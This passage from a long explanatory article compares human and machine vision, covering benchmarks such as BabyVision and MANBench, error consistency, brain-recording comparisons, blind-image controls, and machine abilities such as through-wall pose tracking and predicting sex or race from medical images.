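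On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is a perfect score, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, a network that supplies VGGT's first stage of processing, scored 28.5% on its own. VGGT's extra training on several views seems to explain its higher score, although the researchers also obtained the two models' answers differently. They derived DINOv2's answers from how similar its representations of separate pictures were, while VGGT could process two pictures together.

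VGGT also predicted which trials people would find hard. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by the model's confidence, and people's accuracy rose from 63.0% in the lowest group to 92.5% in the highest. For each trial, they also found the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which the model reached the right answer and no longer changed it. People took longer on trials that needed more layers, with group averages ranging from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds.

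These correlations, 0.83 for accuracy and 0.80 for response time, are between group averages, which smooth out most trial-to-trial variation. When the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation between layers and response time was only 0.16. Bonnen and colleagues caution that the match may reflect how hard each trial is rather than a shared method. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes each pair in a single pass.

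### Comparing models with brain recordings

Researchers can also compare activity inside a model with activity in the brain. Xiao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, recorded from ten people as they watched rapid sequences of photographs. They gave the same photographs to 32 models and predicted the EEG signal from a weighted sum of the numbers inside each model. They fitted the weights with ridge regression, which discourages large weights, and tested the predictions on photographs left out of the fitting.

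The correlation between predicted and recorded signals ranged from 0.21 for LLaVA-v1.5 to 0.26 for InternVL3.5-38B. A random baseline gave almost exactly zero. The models' middle layers, roughly the eighth to the sixteenth, best matched brain activity 100 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Human vision also works in stages, processing simple features such as edges before whole objects.

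A match like this shows that the model contains some of the information about the picture that the brain responds to. A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in the signal, although part of the rest is noise that no model could predict. The match doesn't show that the model uses the information for the same purpose as the brain, or even that both respond to the same feature. Photographs of animals usually contain both fur and animal shapes, so a model that detects fur could predict the activity of a brain area that responds to shape.

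CORnet-S shows that a model can have a high brain score and still behave unlike people. Its designers built it to resemble the brain, and in 2019 it led the Brain-Score ranking. When Geirhos and colleagues tested it on the pictures with conflicting cues, its kappa with people was 0.066, slightly below ResNet-50's 0.068. Its agreement with ResNet-50 was much higher, with a kappa of 0.711.

### The dispute over networks as models of human vision

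*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, criticizes the evidence many researchers give for calling neural networks the best models of human vision. The networks classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain signals, but the paper argues that such scores don't reveal which features of a picture produce the good predictions. To find out, a psychologist would change one feature, keep the others constant and see whether people's responses change. According to the paper, networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments.

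The replies disputed what these failures imply. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes fixing them with better training data and learning algorithms. Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied in 2023 that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. On that view, one network's failure is evidence against that network but doesn't rule out others. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, defended models that work directly from images and a common scheme for evaluating them. Such models make a definite prediction for every picture, which a theory stated only in words often can't do.

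Later results support the view that training matters a great deal. Newer training methods more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained when pictures were split into 36 pieces, and training on several views brought VGGT to human level on a task that earlier networks had failed. We therefore can't judge what neural networks can explain from the networks of 2022 alone.

The criticism of the scores is still valid. In the visual-search study, a correlation of 0.82 suggested a close match between people and models, and only a separate analysis of displays with and without the target showed how differently they behaved. The two sides' proposals are compatible, since psychological experiments can also become part of a common evaluation scheme, as Athreya and Malladi's reuse of published data shows.

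### Which claims depend on similar perception

Accuracy is enough to support a claim that a system is superhuman at a task, if it is measured on the right cases and under fair conditions. A program that finds more tumours than radiologists do is useful even if it works in a completely different way.

Different mistakes can be an advantage. Suppose a radiologist and a program each judge 90% of scans correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of scans. Both are wrong on about 5% if kappa is 0.44, and on 10% if kappa is 1. The program is therefore a better second reader if its errors differ from the radiologist's, provided the clinic has a good way to settle disagreements.

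Similarity matters when people have to predict a system's mistakes. Someone supervising a driver-assistance system will probably watch closely in fog, because people see badly in it too, but may not expect a mistake on a clear road. Unexpected mistakes are a concern because models still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. Error consistency is useful here, but the supervisor also needs to know what kind of mistake to expect, which kappa doesn't measure.

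A model used in place of people also needs to perceive things similarly. If a designer uses one to check whether readers will confuse two colours in a chart, the model should confuse the colours that people confuse. If it distinguished colours better than people do, the designer would approve charts that people can't read. Because human-like behaviour varied so much across Athreya and Malladi's tasks, the designer would have to test the model specifically on which colours it confuses.

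The most demanding claim is that a model explains human vision. Such a model should make the same mistakes as people, respond as they do when an experimenter changes one feature at a time, and have internal steps that correspond to those in the brain. None of the models compared here has passed all three tests. VGGT comes closest on three-dimensional shape, where it matches people's accuracy and predicts which trials they find hard, but there is no evidence yet that it reaches its answers the way people do.

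## Visual tasks that people find easy and models find hard

Puzzles made for children have exposed some of the largest differences between human and machine vision. In 2024 researchers began to turn such puzzles into tests. *Vision language models are blind* asked models to count how often two lines cross and to judge whether two circles overlap. BLINK, from the same year, included matching a point in one photograph to the same point in a photograph from another angle. Later tests added mazes, folded paper and shapes to rotate mentally. Almost none of these tasks require specialist knowledge, so a wrong answer usually means that the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it.

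### Three lines and three bins

One task in *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each connected to one of three coloured bins by a winding line. The lines cross. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow one and the apple core's to the green one. Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's best models, got the newspaper right and swapped the other two. According to its written reasoning, it followed the cup's line to the left, down the outer edge, along the bottom and up to the green bin. Chen and colleagues conclude that it switched lines at a crossing.

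The information needed to answer can be lost at several stages. If a crossing falls inside a single patch, the vector for that patch has to record which line goes where. The pixels contain this information, but the model keeps it only if it learned to in training. If the software shrinks the picture first, two lines a few pixels apart may merge before the model receives them.

Information about position can also weaken inside the image encoder. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) divided pictures into 16 blocks and compared the patch vectors at each layer of an encoder. In the early layers, vectors from the same block were more alike than vectors from different blocks. By layer 23 this difference had almost disappeared, which would make it harder to tell one region from another. Lan and colleagues offer this loss only as a possible explanation for models' errors.

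The model also has to reason in words, and "goes left, then down" may describe several lines in the same tangle. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures they examined to this conversion to language. Errors also accumulate along the line, so a model that chooses the right branch at 90% of crossings gets through ten of them without a mistake only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. At 99% per crossing, the figure is about 90%, so a modest improvement at each crossing can raise the overall score substantially.

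If language were the main obstacle, models should do better when they can draw the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with three image generators on 280 adapted questions. The best, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved any of the mazes. This isn't a clean comparison, because the generators are different programs from the models that answered in words, but it gives little support to the idea that models see the right path and can't describe it.

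Learned expectations can also override what a picture shows, but they probably didn't cause this mistake. Many cities collect food waste in green bins, so a model relying on that association would have correctly put the apple core in the green bin.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

People scored 95.7% on BLINK, far above the leading models of 2024. *MANBench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave nine visual tasks to 575 people in China. The average person scored 62.3% and the best 90.9%, while random guessing would give 24.1%. One task removed the corner of a picture and offered four pieces to fill the gap. People chose the right piece 81.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the best of eight open models.

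BabyVision followed in January 2026, with 388 questions of 22 kinds. Chen and colleagues took their first examples from textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12, then collected similar pictures from the internet. Two experts had to agree on each answer. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered every question.

| Kind of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
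| Follow a curve through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Work out the result of folding paper | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Find the matching pattern | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
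| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four questions, and all the children came from one school. The abstract says that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", but the three-year-olds did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on these questions.

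The gap between adults and the best systems on BabyVision has since almost closed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model and published results with it that included scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves the best system 3.6 points behind the adults, compared with 44.4 points in January. Anthropic's Opus models rose from 14.2% for version 4.5 to 81.2% for version 4.8.

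These newer scores come from models that could run Python code, a tool the January test didn't provide. A short program can find the way through a maze without anything like human sight. Kimi's table gives BabyVision scores only with Python, but for some other tests it gives scores with and without it. Python raised Fable 5's score from 88.9% to 93.5% on questions about scientific charts, and from 23% to 46% on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, so its effect on BabyVision could be small or large. The systems can now solve these puzzles nearly as well as adults, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement is in the models' own vision.

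Kimi also reports results on PerceptionBench, an in-house test of basic visual perception. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7% and Fable 5 scored 57.2%, so the models that nearly matched adults on BabyVision still made many mistakes on other elementary questions. The table gives no human score for PerceptionBench, so it's unclear whether the models do worse than people on it. The table also leaves out BLINK and MANBench, so it doesn't show whether the gaps those tests revealed have closed.

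### Answering without using the picture

A model can also answer a visual question correctly without seeing what the question is about. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, without being given the images. *Seeing without Looking* examines this problem in seven open models by asking the same question with the image removed (the blind control) or damaged in several ways.

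Two of the tests show how much the result depends on the questions. POPE asks whether a certain object is in a photograph, and half of the correct answers are "yes". A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that also require general knowledge, with four options each. Guessing therefore earns 50% on the first and 25% on the second. If $s$ is a model's normal score, $s_{\text{blind}}$ its score without the image and $g$ the score from guessing, the share of its advantage over guessing that survives is

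$$\frac{s_{\text{blind}}-g}{s-g}.$$

Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model, scored 90% on A-OKVQA with the pictures and 51% without them. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model kept 40% of its advantage over chance (26 of 65 percentage points) without the pictures. The other six models kept between 25% and 39%. On POPE, the models' scores fell to between 50% and 57% without the pictures, leaving almost none of their advantage over chance. Lan and colleagues describe all these scores without pictures as close to chance, which is right for POPE but not for A-OKVQA.

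Blacking out three-quarters of each photograph lowered the models' scores much less. They still scored 76% to 81% on POPE, compared with 94% to 98% on the intact photographs, and kept about 60% to 70% of their advantage over guessing. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the test doesn't require detailed vision. But they didn't test people on the blacked-out photographs, and people might also do well by inferring what is hidden from what is visible. For example, they could guess that there is a fork from seeing a plate and half a knife.

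The researchers then hid the object itself in photographs that contained it. With the original photographs, the models answered "yes" 93% to 99% of the time. When the researchers blacked out only the object's pixels, the models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time. This is partly reasonable, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove strongly suggests that there was a glove. When the researchers blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, which removed its outline, the models answered "yes" 44% to 84% of the time.

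Replacing the object gave clearer evidence of expectations overriding the image. The researchers used an image generator to put something unrelated in the object's place, so the right answer should have been "no" unless the photograph contained a second example. Of the six models tested this way, the best still answered "yes" 27% of the time and the worst 63%. The models also rarely answered "unknown" when that was an option. With no picture at all, six of the seven never did, and the other did 11% of the time.

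All seven models were open and fairly small, so the percentages don't apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. The method would work on those systems too, and it matters most for tests where ordinary scenes make the answer predictable. In the bin puzzle, nothing in the question reveals where the lines go, and a blind guess has a one-in-six chance of matching all three items.

### Moravec's paradox

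In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing feels easy to us because we don't notice the difficult processing the brain does.

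The results of January 2026 seemed to fit it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU's college-level questions and 49.7% on BabyVision's puzzles from children's books. But BabyVision consists almost entirely of tasks people find easy, so it can't show whether models do better on tasks people find hard. MANBench is more useful because its tasks vary much more in difficulty for people. The table shows InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, which had the highest overall score of the eight open models.

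| MANBench task | Average person | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing corner | 81.6% | 45.6% |
| Count objects and find number patterns | 76.9% | 70.9% |
| Combine a text with an image | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| Compare several images | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| Find the place that a text describes | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Infer an emotion or association | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| Imagine objects in space | 54.6% | 38.0% |
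| Solve abstract puzzles and mazes | 38.8% | 38.7% |
| Answer questions that need knowledge | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| All 1,314 questions | 62.3% | 59.8% |

The rank correlation between the nine tasks' difficulty for people and for the model is slightly positive, at 0.18. It would be strongly negative if the tasks that were easier for people were generally harder for the model. Two tasks account for most of the disagreement: the missing corner, which was easiest for people and one of the hardest for the model, and the knowledge questions, which were hardest for people and among the easiest for the model. Without those two tasks, the correlation is 0.86, although excluding them after seeing the results exaggerates the agreement. Across the 22 kinds of BabyVision question, the adults' scores and Gemini 3 Pro's are also positively correlated, at about 0.39. As in the visual-search experiments, people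 and models tended to find the same things hard.

Some expert tasks are also hard for machines. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests whether models can interpret scientific images when they have tools for running code and inspecting the picture. In November the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, well below what Fable 5 had achieved on the children's puzzles in July. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, and VIALS-AA gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly in all three attempts. Using the tools more didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two scored 60% and 59%.

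Whether developers have worked on a task seems to matter more than whether people find it easy. Chen and colleagues, five of whom work at Moonshot AI, collected 1,400 training examples in the same way as the test questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 85.7%. The developers haven't disclosed how much they trained on such puzzles, and Python accounts for some of the improvement, but such a large gain within six months suggests the limitation was not as deep as supposed. The gap on the ARC-AGI-3 games has also closed, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%.

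Poor perception may even explain some failures that researchers attribute to poor reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that models struggled with the original ARC puzzles mainly because they misread the coloured grids. If a model mistakes the position of one square, it can infer the wrong rule even when its reasoning is sound.

Moravec's paradox therefore describes fairly well the order in which machines gained some abilities, but it predicts poorly how long the remaining gaps will last. These tests use still pictures, so they provide little evidence about the other half of Moravec's claim, which concerned movement. The PerceptionBench results also show that a high score on one test doesn't establish that a model is good at perception in general.

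### Why an average can mislead

InternVL2.5-78B-MPO scored 36 points below the average person on MANBench's missing-corner task and 43 points above on its knowledge questions. These gaps mostly cancel out in the overall score, which is only 2.4 points below the average person's and makes the model look almost human-level.

The overall ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes. If MANBench had 240 knowledge questions instead of 120, and people and the model had answered the extra ones as well as they did the originals, the model's average would have risen to 61.5% and the human average would have fallen to 60.2%. Someone could then have claimed that the model's visual ability was better than the average person's, although the model would have been just as bad at finding the missing corner.

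An average score can support the claim that a system did better than people on the mix of questions tested. To support a claim of superhuman perception, the developers would also have to report the score for each task, show that the system needed the picture to answer, and say whether it used code. Even then, someone who wants a system to read wiring diagrams should look first at how well it follows lines.

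## What machines can perceive and people cannot

Some programs can track a person's posture through a wall, tell whether a photographed retina belongs to a man or a woman, or compare one face with a million others. No person can do any of these unaided, but the reasons differ. Programs track posture through walls using radio signals, which human senses can't detect. Retinal photographs contain patterns that people can look at without noticing. People can compare faces, but no one has the time and patience to compare a million.

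### Radio signals through walls

Radio waves pass through many obstacles that block light, and they reflect strongly off the human body. *Through-Wall Pose Imaging in Real-Time* (2019) describes a system that turns these reflections into a moving stick figure with 15 points.

To train such a system, the researchers needed to know where each person's joints were, which is hard to tell from a radio recording, so they placed a camera next to the antennas and recorded with both at once. A vision program, the "teacher", found the 15 points in each video frame. A second network, the "student", learned to predict the same points from the radio signal alone. After training, the student no longer needs the camera, so it can keep working when something blocks the view.

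*MIMORPHEUS* (2026) reviews several similar systems that followed. Some recover three-dimensional figures, and others use the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when the person reflecting it moves. These systems still need a lot of training data collected with their own equipment.

A person facing a blank wall can only guess what someone behind it is doing, so a system that locates people's joints through walls needs a test other than comparison with human performance. A second camera in the next room could show how far the predicted joints are from the real ones. The system is superhuman only in its access to the scene, because the elbows and knees it learns to mark are ones that anyone watching the video could point to.

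### Sex and age in retinal photographs

Eye doctors photograph the retina to look for disease. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. It tested them on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

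The networks' age predictions were off by an average of 3.26 years in the British group and 3.42 in the American one. Predicting the group's average age for everyone would have given average errors of 7.06 and 8.48 years. For sex, the networks had an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a program gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's.

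The networks were much worse at predicting other things. Their average error for systolic blood pressure was 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg for always guessing the average, and their predictions of body-mass index were barely better than guessing the average. For heart attacks and similar events within five years, their AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator, but only 150 patients in the test group had such an event.

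Poplin and colleagues compared their networks with guessing, not with people. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested whether people could identify sex from the retina, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal images, one male and one female, with no time limit. The ophthalmologists picked the male retina 51.6% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The claim of superhuman performance is therefore well supported for sex. Neither study measured how well doctors can judge age.

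Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reported an AUC of 0.93. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients. They reported an AUC of only 0.80 for sex and an average error of 6.3 years for age. Machines do have this ability, but their accuracy depends heavily on the patients and the training data.

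### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The X-rays came from three large collections. The networks' AUCs were between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other collections. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

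The evidence about human ability is weaker. Gichoya and colleagues say radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible, but they report no experiment in which radiologists tried it. The best evidence is indirect. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the networks still did well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could not even recognise as X-rays.

The ability matters because a program meant to diagnose disease could detect a patient's race without anyone intending it to, and then treat groups differently. Earlier studies had found such programs less accurate for some groups. This study shows one way that could happen, but not that the programs in those studies used race.

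### Faces and places at scale

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gave groups of people a hard test of whether two photographs showed the same person. Seven "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional natural memory for faces, scored 97%, trained forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that, when judging faces, examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale and agreed more with one another, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers.

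*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* also compared the two expert groups with neural networks and found all three about equally accurate. The networks' clear advantage is speed. Someone who spent ten seconds on each comparison would need about 2,800 hours to check one face against a million others.

Searching at this scale also produces more errors. A program that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in 100,000 will produce about ten false matches in a search of a million faces. Someone then has to check the results, as passport officers do when they use face recognition to look for fraud, and that person can make mistakes too. On a test designed to resemble that job, super-recognisers scored 76%, examiners 69% and students 46%.

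There is a direct comparison with people for locating photographs. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a Google Street View scene and guess where it is. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, trained a network on four pictures from each of 100,000 places in the game. They divided the world into cells that mostly follow administrative borders, and the network learned to give each cell a probability. A near miss earned partial credit during training. If $D_i$ is the distance from the true location to the centre of cell $i$, and $D_n$ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell, the credit for cell $i$ is

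$$y_i=\exp\left(-\frac{D_i-D_n}{75\text{ km}}\right).$$

A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct one gets a credit of about 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets about 0.02. The program then compares the new pictures with training pictures from the five most likely cells and uses the location of the best match as its guess.

PIGEON, a model that guesses where Street View images were taken, had a median error of 44 km on 5,000 new places. It got within 25 km 40% of the time, but within 1 km only 5% of the time. In 458 blind matches of the game GeoGuessr, it outperformed players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%. It also won all six games against one of the world's best professionals, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two were evenly matched.

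Most of PIGEON's advantage probably comes from the number of places it can draw on. A dedicated player could study each of the 100,000 places for a minute in about 1,700 hours, but nobody would remember them all.

General-purpose models can play the game too. *GeoAgent* (2026) let several of them turn around and move through the scene before guessing. In rounds that ended with the right city, GPT-5 Mini's guesses were within 500 km of the target on average by the third action. In rounds that ended with the wrong city, exploring hardly helped any of the models. This difference is weaker evidence for the value of exploring than it seems, because any round that ends with the right city must end close to the target.

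### Comparing people with an ideal observer

Comparing people with a program shows which did better, but not how much information both missed. An ideal observer is a calculation that uses all the information in a signal. It sets the upper limit on accuracy, which provides a standard that doesn't depend on either the people or the program.

Suppose an observer sees two noisy scans, one of a malignant lesion and one of a benign lesion, and has to pick the malignant one. For each scan $g$, the ideal observer calculates the likelihood ratio

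$$\Lambda(g)=\frac{p(g\mid\text{malignant})}{p(g\mid\text{benign})},$$

which is how much more probable that exact scan would be if the lesion were malignant. It then chooses the scan with the higher ratio. Noise will sometimes make it choose wrongly, but no person or program given the same scans can be right more often on average.

Psychologists measure how well an observer separates two such groups with a number called $d'$ ("d-prime"). Each scan gives the observer some amount of evidence for malignancy, and noise makes that amount vary. $d'$ is the difference between the average evidence from malignant scans and from benign ones, divided by the standard deviation. An observer who can only guess has a $d'$ of 0. If the observer picks correctly from a share $P$ of the pairs, then

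$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(P),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because each choice involves noise from two scans. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* gives the usual definition of efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency}=\left(\frac{d'_{\text{observer}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2.$$

Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, measured efficiency for six people without medical training. The two lesions in each pair differed in size, edge sharpness or internal uniformity. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of $\sqrt{2} \times z(0.80) = \sqrt{2} \times 0.84 = 1.19$. If the ideal observer were right on 95.4% of the same pairs, its $d'$ would be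 2.38, and the person's efficiency would be $(1.19/2.38)^2$, or 25%.

The average efficiencies in the experiment were between 10% and 40%. At 25%, a person would need four independent scans of a lesion, combined perfectly, to do as well as the ideal observer does with one. A program could therefore do much better than people at this task. If people were 100% efficient, no program could beat them using the same scans.

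Low efficiency can mean that the information never reached the brain, or that it did and the person failed to use it. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains how ideal observers can distinguish these losses. Researchers calculate how well one ideal observer would perform using the light that enters the eye, and how well another would perform using the signals left after the eye's blur, limited number of cones and noise. Suppose the first has a $d'$ of 3, the second has a $d'$ of 2, and the person has a $d'$ of 1. The eye then passes on $(2/3)^2$, or 44%, of the useful information, and the person uses $(1/2)^2$, or 25%, of what remains. Overall efficiency is 11%.

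In the lesion experiment, loss of fine detail in the eye can't explain much of the participants' performance. The finest detail on the screen was 9.9 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of the visual field, and people can see up to about 60, so the participants evidently received much more information than they used.

The wall is the opposite case because people never receive the information. The visible light reaching someone in front of the wall contains nothing about a person behind it, so even an ideal observer limited to that light would have to guess.

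For photographs of real patients, nobody can calculate the ideal observer exactly, because nobody knows how probable each possible picture is. Researchers can train a neural network as a substitute. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) describes adding layers to a network until its accuracy stops improving. *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection* (2021) notes that a network that is too small will fall short of the ideal. A network's score on new pictures is therefore evidence that an ideal observer could do at least as well. An AUC of 0.97 shows that retinal photographs contain plenty of information about sex, and the network may have missed more.

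### Whether the model is detecting the scanner

That information might come from the camera instead of the eye. Suppose one clinic treats mostly women and its camera gives pictures a slight blue tint. A network could then predict sex quite well from the tint and learn nothing about retinas. Researchers have several ways to check for such shortcuts:

- **Testing elsewhere:** use pictures from hospitals that supplied no training data.
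- **Holding equipment constant:** train on pictures from a single scanner or hospital.
- **Testing the suspect alone:** see how well the suspected clue predicts the answer without the picture.
- **Matching patients:** make the groups alike in age, disease or anything else that might give the answer away.
- **Hiding parts of the picture:** remove the corners, the bones or the fine detail and test again.

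Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations for how neural networks predict a patient's race from medical images. The networks still predicted race well on images from other hospitals, and when they were trained on images from only one hospital or one type of equipment. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached at most 0.65. Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid from the images made little difference, so the networks weren't relying on a label in the corner.

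A network trained on patients with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of 0.75, compared with the usual 0.97 or so. This drop deserves more attention. It could mean that disease was the clue, but balancing the groups may also have left fewer training pictures. The researchers never identified what the networks were using.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reached a different conclusion about ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks could predict age and sex from the videos, even at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This doesn't refute the X-ray result, since X-rays show different parts of the body, but it does show that an ability to predict race from one type of scan may not extend to another.

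A scanner artefact is therefore an unlikely explanation for the X-ray results. But self-reported race is a social category and isn't directly visible in any organ. The networks probably combine many small differences in bodies, health and living conditions, which could vary from country to country.

The original retinal study was a weaker test of this objection than it appears, because Poplin and colleagues tested new patients from the same two sources as their training data. When Korot and colleagues tested their network on photographs from outside its training source, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Some of what the network had learned was evidently specific to the original patients or cameras, but it kept most of its ability.

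Later studies also controlled for disease. Delavari and colleagues left out photographs of diseased eyes, and their network still predicted sex better than chance. It failed when they shuffled the "male" and "female" labels before training, as it should. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* instead used patients with diabetic eye disease and matched the men and women on age, ethnicity and disease severity, and its network could still predict sex.

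### Teaching people to recognise the pattern

Delavari and colleagues also tried to find out what their network had learned and teach it to people. They mapped the areas that most affected its answers, and used software to alter photographs so that the network would rate them as more male or more female. From these pictures they listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine of these held up on 100 new photographs, and five of the nine also held up on another 400. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

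The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then had about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the differences between male and female retinas and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists picked the male retina 65.9% of the time, up from 51.6%, and the other group did so 66.2% of the time, up from 52.0%. The ophthalmologists' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage on this task before or after the training.

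The training can't have changed the participants' eyes, so at least some of the information must have been reaching their brains all along. It is less certain that the five differences helped, because the study had no group that practised with feedback but without the presentation, and such a group might have improved too. The clearest difference, the number of branching points, was only 0.30 standard deviations on the 400 photographs. Someone who judged only by the number of branching points, and counted them perfectly, would be right on about 58% of similar pairs, so the participants probably combined several clues.

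An AUC can be read as the share of male–female pairs that a program would get right, so the formula for $d'$ allows a rough comparison of all these results. The last column uses the best network as a stand-in for the ideal observer.

| Observer | Correct on pairs | $d'$ | Efficiency relative to the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% | 0.06 | Less than 0.1% |
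| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% | 0.58 | 5% |
| Network used to find the differences | 72.8% | 0.86 | 10% |
| Formula based on known retinal features | 77.9% | 1.09 | 17% |
| Best network, from the 2017 study | 97% | 2.66 | 100% |

These observers judged different photographs, so the figures are approximate. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes the earlier work on young adults that produced the formula in the fourth row. The formula uses features that doctors can already measure, such as the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels.

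People learned a useful part of the skill in 15 minutes but still performed far worse than the best network. Longer training might help, but nobody can teach the specific features behind the networks' predictions until someone identifies them. As late as 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* described those features as elusive.

### Whether the advantage is only better equipment

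Some critics of the word "superintelligence" argue that "super" describes a machine's equipment, not its intelligence. They say machines perform the same kinds of mental operations as people, but with faster processors, larger memories and more data. Similarly, a crane can lift more than a person can, but we don't consider that a new kind of lifting. The critics add that people could follow anything a machine worked out if they had enough time and a good explanation.

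The argument fits radio sensing well. Without the antennas, the system would have no more information about the next room than a person does. Interpreting the reflections still takes skill, but the network produces the same stick figure that a person could draw from a video. Face search also fits, because people can make each comparison themselves and only lack the time to make a million.

The argument fits retinal photographs less well, because neither a better sensor nor a faster processor explains why the network did better than the ophthalmologists. They had the same kind of picture as the network and could look at it for as long as they liked, yet they did no better than chance.

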